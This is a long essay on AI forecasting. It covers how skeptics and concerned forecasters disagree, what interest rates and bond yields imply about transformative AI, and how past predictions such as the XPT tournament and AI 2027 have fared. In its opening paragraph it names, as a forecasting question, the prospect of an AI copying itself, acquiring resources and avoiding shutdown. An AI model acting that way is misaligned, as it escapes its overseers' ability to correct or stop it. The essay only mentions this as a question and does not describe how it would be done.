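Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In an example from the report, a skeptic who starts at 1 percent would fall to 0.4 percent if the answer to a question was no, and rise to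 about 3.4 percent if it was yes, which is still far below 25 percent.

Many AI capability milestones and AI's near-term economic effects divided the two sides even less. An economic boom by 2030 would therefore probably not settle their argument about catastrophe.

The two groups also largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88 percent chance. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

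Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore about speed. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

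Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind by someone trustworthy suggests new evidence, though people may also want to agree with their friends. Either way, opinion within a group could shift quickly once a few respected members changed their minds.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing opponents together. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On both extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. The two sides' conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs compared on extinction, but in only 37 percent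 on jobs. For example, an optimist who expects AI to create new occupations and a pessimist who expects painful layoffs first could both be right.

Forecasts and causal beliefs are easier to test against events than values are. But participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues found few tests with results due by 2030 that would bring the two sides much closer together.

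## What financial markets imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts turn out wrong. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) therefore look at what people with "skin in the game" believe. The price a buyer will pay today for a bond that pays out in 2056 depends partly on what the buyer expects life to be like by then. The price therefore reflects a forecast, though economists disagree about how to interpret it.

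### Why a boom or a catastrophe should raise interest rates

The main argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation. Most people prefer to spread their consumption over their lives. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save either, so a widely expected catastrophe should have the same effect. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

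r = ρ + δ + γg

- **r** is the real interest rate.
- **ρ** is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year.
- **δ** is the chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone.
- **g** is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
- **γ** measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

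Suppose ρ is 1 percent, δ is zero and γ is 1. If everyone expects growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If investors instead see a 20 percent chance that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, expected growth becomes 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2, or 7.6 percent, and the interest rate rises to about 8.6 percent.

This calculation ignores uncertainty, which matters a great deal for long-term bonds. A payment is worth most in the futures where people are poorest, so the 80 percent chance of ordinary growth affects the price more than its probability alone would. The table accounts for this, assuming that whichever growth rate occurs lasts for the bond's whole life. It gives the real yield, which is the annual return to someone who holds the bond until it pays out.

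| Length of bond | Real yield, 2% growth certain | Real yield, 20% chance of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.8% |

After 30 years of 30 percent growth, people would be about 2,600 times as rich and would hardly notice the payment from an old bond, so the price of a 30-year bond depends almost entirely on the other scenario. A 20 percent chance of human extinction within ten years would raise the ten-year yield to about 5.3 percent, close to the 5.1 percent in the table. We therefore can't tell from the yield alone whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

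### The case that markets do not expect transformative AI

In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.

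Investors may also have thought transformative AI was possible but unlikely. In the table, a 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds less than one percentage point to a 30-year yield, and even a 50 percent chance adds only about 2.4 points. Low long-term rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors did not consider transformative AI likely, but weak evidence that they gave it no chance.

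The argument also requires real interest rates to rise and fall with expected growth in practice. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tests this with professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about 0.5. With γ at 0.5 instead of 1, the 5.6 points of extra expected growth in the example would add 2.8 points to the interest rate before allowing for uncertainty.

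However, changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues also left out cases where forecasts of GDP growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys. Applying the result to a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent goes far beyond the data.

The formula is also an unreliable way to infer investors' expectations from the level of rates. Britain's ten-year real rate was −0.2 percent at the end of 2022. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, that rate would mean investors expected consumption per person to shrink by 1.2 percent a year for a decade, which is hard to believe. Other factors, such as an aging population saving for retirement, clearly influence rates too.

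Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals for evidence of how the risk of catastrophe affects saving. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it does not show that investors respond the same way to a small chance of human extinction.

### How bond yields move when companies release new models

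If the theory is right, news that AI is advancing faster than expected should raise long-term yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields fall after such news.

The study first covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, from the first ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Around these dates, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts often get early access.

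Andrews and Farboodi compared these movements with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. A result as strong as the one they found within 15 trading days of a release would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. For 30 trading days the figure was 13 percent, so the evidence that the decline lasts is weaker. Every trading day in 2025 was also within six weeks of a release, which makes it hard to separate the releases' effects from each other or from other news.

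They then sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and changed little around the other 13. This makes coincidence less likely, because unrelated events would have had to lower yields mainly around the more impressive releases.

In the formula, a lower r can come from a lower g or a lower δ. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be a catastrophe or a world so rich that money no longer matters. They found that changes in uncertainty about growth played little role.

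These figures are hard to believe if taken literally. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 percentage points, most of the 2 percent in the earlier example. They would also mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth each time AI turned out better than expected. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations, such as gains that go mainly to people who already own a lot.

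Andrews and Farboodi now interpret their results more cautiously. In October 2025, they wrote that bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. In the 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously, but that the data can't show which effects investors expect.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", also found declines. They studied the "neutral" real rate, the short-term rate investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their estimates rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around 26 AI releases, an average of only about 0.01 points per release. They took the release dates from Andrews and Farboodi, so this is not independent confirmation.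 If AI news caused the much larger declines that Andrews and Farboodi found, most of that news must have reached investors outside those three-day periods.

### Yields, share prices and borrowing in late 2026

In a March 2026 interview, published as Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Rates have risen since. The US ten-year real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, averaged 2.04 percent in May 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), and reached 2.91 percent on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

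With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, a yield of 2.91 percent corresponds to growth of about 1.9 percent per person, which is ordinary and close to the median economist's forecast. But the 1.3-point rise since 2022 could also reflect a modest chance of something extreme. If AI were the only cause, the rise would correspond to about a 12 percent chance that humanity dies out within ten years, or about a 13 percent chance that growth of 30 percent starts now and lasts for the decade. If the boom started later in the decade, the same yield would imply a higher chance.

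AI is almost certainly not the only cause. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, also cites the conflict in the Middle East, higher energy prices and worries about government debt. It adds that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. This mechanism differs from the one in the formula, because borrowing to build data centers raises interest rates today even if nobody expects to be much richer in ten years.

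Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the biggest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. To borrow this much, the companies must expect AI to earn a lot, and their lenders must expect repayment. But a company can earn a good return by taking business from competitors, without making the whole economy grow faster. The Bank also calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that such deals make the underlying demand hard to judge.

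信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the Bank of England's findings, reports that share valuations are still high on some measures despite recent falls, and depend heavily on AI delivering the profits investors expect. High share prices for AI companies therefore suggest optimism about their profits, but they are a poor guide to whether investors expect transformative AI, because faster growth in the whole economy can lower share prices.

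If dividends grow as fast as the economy, a share is worth roughly its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate. Suppose the interest rate is 1 percent plus twice the growth rate. When growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, the interest rate rises from 5 to 7 percent and the gap widens from 3 to 4 percentage points, so the share loses a quarter of its value. If the interest rate rose by less than growth did, the share would gain value instead, and economists disagree about which case is right. Chow and colleagues add that a government might take over a company that built transformative AI, and that its shares would be worth nothing if the AI killed everyone. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 index, or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, around model releases.

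### Why interest rates might not reveal what investors expect

The formula treats the whole population as one person who shares in all growth. A worker who expects AI to make the country richer but might lose their job to it has good reason to save more. Economists call this precautionary saving, and it lowers interest rates. If the gains go mainly to shareholders in AI companies, those shareholders may save most of their extra income, which lowers rates further.

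These effects could be large enough to reverse the prediction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who modeled an economy where AI can do most human work. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. The result shows that interest rates can be low even when investors expect transformative AI, but not that investors do expect it. It also matches the direction of the movements that Andrews and Farboodi found, which the simple formula does not.

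Interest rates also depend on what people expect to be able to buy. Someone who thinks AI will lead to an expensive treatment that adds 20 healthy years to life may save for it, however rich they expect to be. New products can keep extra money valuable as incomes grow. If they do, an expected boom would not raise interest rates, though an expected catastrophe still would.

Even officials who set interest rates disagree about whether AI will lead to higher or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the neutral rate because companies will invest more and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

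Another problem is that few investors are rewarded for correctly predicting what will happen in 2045. A fund manager who bets on higher long-term rates may lose money for years, and clients may leave before the bet pays off. Someone who borrows because they expect extinction benefits only from spending the money beforehand. But investors can profit before transformative AI arrives if other people come to expect it. If that change in expectations raised real yields from 3 to 4 percent, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose about a quarter of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit immediately. Short horizons therefore explain mispricing only if investors also expect others to stay unconvinced for a long time.

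Market prices may also be wrong, in either direction. Few bond traders are experts on AI, and they have no past case of explosive growth to learn from. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned in November that markets may be overvaluing the returns on AI or that profits may arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Shares in AI companies could be too expensive while long-term bond prices reflect too low a chance of a transformation, since the two prices depend on different things.

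### What yields can show about a sudden change

A ten-year real yield depends on how much people expect consumption to grow over the decade, and hardly at all on when in the decade they expect that growth to happen. With the same ρ and γ as in the first example, if everyone were sure that consumption would double in ten years, the yield would be about 8 percent whether they expected growth of 7.2 percent every year or 2 percent for nine years and 67 percent in the tenth.

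Comparing the yields of bonds with different maturities can distinguish the two paths. With steady growth, the nine-year yield would also be about 8 percent, but with a late jump it would be 3 percent. A sharp step in yield between neighboring maturities would suggest that investors expected a sudden change at a particular time.

The expectation of an abrupt change would affect yields mainly around particular maturities only if investors agreed on the date. If they were certain that the change would be abrupt but thought it could come in any of the next 20 years, the effect would be spread over many maturities, and yields would look much as they would before a gradual change. A smooth pattern is therefore not evidence that investors expect AI to transform society gradually.

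A sudden rise in yields would not prove that transformative AI was arriving suddenly, because yields could jump after one impressive demonstration changed many investors' minds, even if AI had been improving steadily for years.

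## How accurate past expectations have proved

Investors' expectations have to be inferred from bond prices, so it is hard to say afterwards whether they were right. Forecasts that give explicit probabilities are easier to check, and enough questions about AI have now been settled to check some of them. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. There is less evidence on how accurately they predicted AI's effects on society, and it is more mixed.

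### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In 2022, for example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did, so their score on that question is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. If none had, it would have been almost zero.

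Good calibration alone does not guarantee a good score. Suppose two of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 20 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16 on average. Another, who gave 80 percent to the two that happened and 10 percent to the rest, scores a better 0.016 because they distinguished the events that happened from those that did not. Measuring calibration also requires many resolved questions, and few AI forecasters have answered enough of them.

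### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass his test about 30 percent of the time, by convincing a judge in a written conversation that it was human. No program came close by then. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analyzed 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Most commonly, that date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

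Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. People have often cited this finding as proof that AI researchers know nothing special about the subject. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as a record of who was an expert, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake.

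Armstrong found that about 54 percent of predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent from other AI researchers and 13 percent from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but they suggest that the people most committed to building AGI expected it soonest.

These failures gave later forecasters good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates. But anyone who concluded that AI always falls short of expectations would have underestimated its progress in the 2020s.

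### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust. It therefore encouraged participants to write persuasive explanations and make accurate forecasts.

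Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Rosenberg and colleagues organized an eight-week debate the next year, with skeptics drawn from the tournament, and it led to similarly little change.

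By September 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
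|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated the speed of AI progress in all four cases, and superforecasters underestimated it more each time. Experts had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

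Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules: assuming nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

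The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the two groups had expected 0.32 million and 0.60 million. These forecasters therefore did not underestimate technology in general. One difference is that hydrogen and carbon capture need new plants and paying customers, whereas raising a test score needs only a better program, but two examples are too few to show that this explains the errors.

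### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

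| Measure | What most panelists expected | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Less than Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Less than Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
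| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

Todd had expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, but it nearly reached that level more than three years early. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misinterpreted benchmark scores. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so low scores can rise sooner than expected.

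The time-horizon forecasts show the first error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's trend since 2019. METR's estimate of the trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast. The comparison is rough because METR measured both trends at 50 percent success, but the panel seems to have expected progress to slow to its earlier pace.

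On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd counts the panel's forecast as already beaten, although the result had passed only the public's median of 3 hours and was just short of the medians for experts and superforecasters. More than seven months of the year still remained, however.

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong, because one group got several benchmarks about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, forecast the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for the math benchmark FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a test of open-ended machine learning problems, they expected a score of 1.1 and the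 best model scored 1.13. They underestimated progress on cybersecurity, where they forecast 62 percent and the result was 82, and overestimated it on a well-known programming test, where they forecast 88 percent and the result was 81.

#### Revenue

Even these enthusiasts badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. They expected $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is sales from a short period, such as a month, projected over a full year. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But if forecasters had started from the right figure, about $6.4 billion, and assumed that revenue would triple, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

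Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. OpenAI's revenue has since proved lower than journalists had reported. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $70 billion figure widely published in September was an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which puts its revenue at about $50 billion. A source gave Reuters nearly the same figure, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

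The superforecasters' forecast was too low even after correcting for different accounting methods. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in September at around $65 billion, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $115 billion, but OpenAI's figure uses a narrower accounting method. Switching to that method cuts OpenAI's revenue by 29 percent, and the same cut would reduce Anthropic's to about $46 billion. The total would then be about $96 billion, still above the forecast with three months to go, though no longer far above it. It is less certain that the companies had already passed $90 billion on that basis in July.

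Todd says his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of all leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

#### A famous mathematics problem

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

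Other forecasters also failed to predict it. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

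### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives dates for its numerical predictions, so its team can calculate how fast real progress is relative to the scenario. At a pace of 75 percent, a year of real progress covers nine months of the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated the pace for 2025 at about 65 percent. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

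That increase does not necessarily mean that AI progress sped up. For the second grading, the team dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by then, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. The results also depend on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, the median over individual predictions was 84 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged over categories instead.

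AI companies' revenue was higher than the scenario projected. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company at $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, less than either OpenAI or Anthropic had by then, even after the correction. The team estimates that AI is speeding up research less than the scenario projected, partly because they now think it helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

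Lifland and colleagues also see no sign that China's government is consolidating the country's AI projects, which happens in the scenario by the middle of 2026. They say their biggest error was in predicting AI's public prominence, at least on the survey question they had chosen to measure it. The leading American companies are within about two months of each other, whereas in the scenario the leader's rivals are three to nine months behind.

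A grade of 70 to 90 percent mainly reflects whether recent trends continued. Many of the scenario's most controversial claims, such as the rapid automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence, concern 2027 and later. People who reject those claims could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

#### The model behind the scenario

The team supported its dates with a simulation, which titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took apart. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objects most to the way the simulation extends METR's time horizons. It gave about 40 percent of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is:

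4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would still reach any level before the end of 2029. The table compares this curve with two exponential ones. All three start at 15 minutes in spring 2025 and ignore any speedup of research by AI.

| Months elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
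|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 22 hours | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two faster curves differ by only about 20 minutes, but after three years one reaches about a week and a half of full-time work and the other about five years. The actual figure after roughly a year was 3.1 hours, higher than all three curves. This is evidence against the slow curve, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two, because METR had revised its tasks in the meantime and Mythos was an unusually strong model.

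titotal made the same point with the 11 data points available in 2025. Two curves with three parameters each fitted them about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other only a few months of work. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend, and they put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never.

When run backward, the simulation also implied that help from AI had made AI research 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of its makers had estimated 3 to 30 percent. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the simulation. This mistake affects the grading, because the AI Futures Project found that time horizons had moved at 104 percent of the pace of a typical simulation run but only 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph.

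Lifland acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. But he and Kokotajlo maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build a better model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, accepts much of it but defends using such models. titotal declined to offer an alternative, and thinks people should make plans that would work in many possible futures.

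Both sides have since gained some support. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues describe serious weaknesses in relying on time horizons, and Lifland now thinks his own guess of 2030 for a superhuman coder looks better than his model's December 2028. The model's errors remove a reason to believe its forecast but don't show that the forecast is false, and AI has so far progressed faster than most of titotal's readers would have guessed from the critique.

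### Forecasts of effects on society

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that there is a shortage of them.

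Hinton predicted how well machines would read scans, and concluded that training new radiologists would become pointless. We can't judge the first claim by the number of radiologists. The second could be wrong even if machines beat doctors at reading scans, because radiologists also do other work, hospitals are slow to change, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

By September 2026, the ledger, an anonymous site that has AI models check its verdicts, had judged five predictions and counted four as wrong. The wrong ones were Hinton's, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one counted as correct was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would win Olympiad gold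 by 2025.

Labeling predictions "missed" doesn't distinguish those that come true a year late from those that never do. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they promise within six months usually takes six to 18 months. This estimate may hold for products and abilities, but there is little evidence that it holds for jobs, since the period covered by Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment doesn't end until 2030.

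Todd and most other forecasters he considered correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". A forecast of no change would have been just as accurate, so this success is less impressive than it sounds. It also doesn't favor one view of AI's future over another, since even *AI 2027* has only a small rise in unemployment by late 2027.

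Forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6 percent did. An analysis of AI forecasts on the site Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

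Revenue and AI-assisted work both measure real use, and both grew faster than forecasters expected, so it is too simple to say that people expect too little of the technology and too much of its effects. The errors seem to depend on how much has to change before an effect appears. A company can start paying for AI in a day, while layoffs, new laws and shifts in public opinion also depend on what many other people decide. This is only a guess, because there are so few results.

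### What a track record can prove

The superforecasters' four wrong answers about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament may amount to little more than one independent error. Their probabilities, read as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened, averaged 9.7 percent. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would average 9.7 percent or lower by bad luck only about once in 1,000 times. If all four depended entirely on how fast language models improved, this would happen about once in ten times. The true chance lies somewhere in between, so the result is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress in those years, but weak evidence that they always will.

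The choice of questions also affects who looks accurate. Forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers, which benchmarks provide. But the tasks that are easiest to score are often the easiest to train AI on, so a record based on benchmarks may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress in general. A list of the best-known public predictions has the opposite bias, because cautious predictions attract little attention.

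*AI 2027* is also hard to grade because it follows its authors' modal (single most likely) dates, not their medians. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Mid-2027 is 27 months after April 2025 and mid-2028 is 39 months after, so progress matching Kokotajlo's median would run at about 70 percent of the scenario's speed. By that rough measure, a pace of 70 to 90 percent is slower than the scenario but at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied, and well ahead of Lifland's.

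Someone who forecasts benchmark scores accurately may still be wrong about how AI will affect society. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that people can agree about future scores but disagree about what they mean. An AI can do well on tidy test problems without being able to automate AI research, which involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once.

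In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, so the short-run results give little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophe to believe.

The next set of questions from that tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Another is about the share of adults in the labor force in rich countries. The results will show how well the same people predicted both AI's capabilities and its effect on work.

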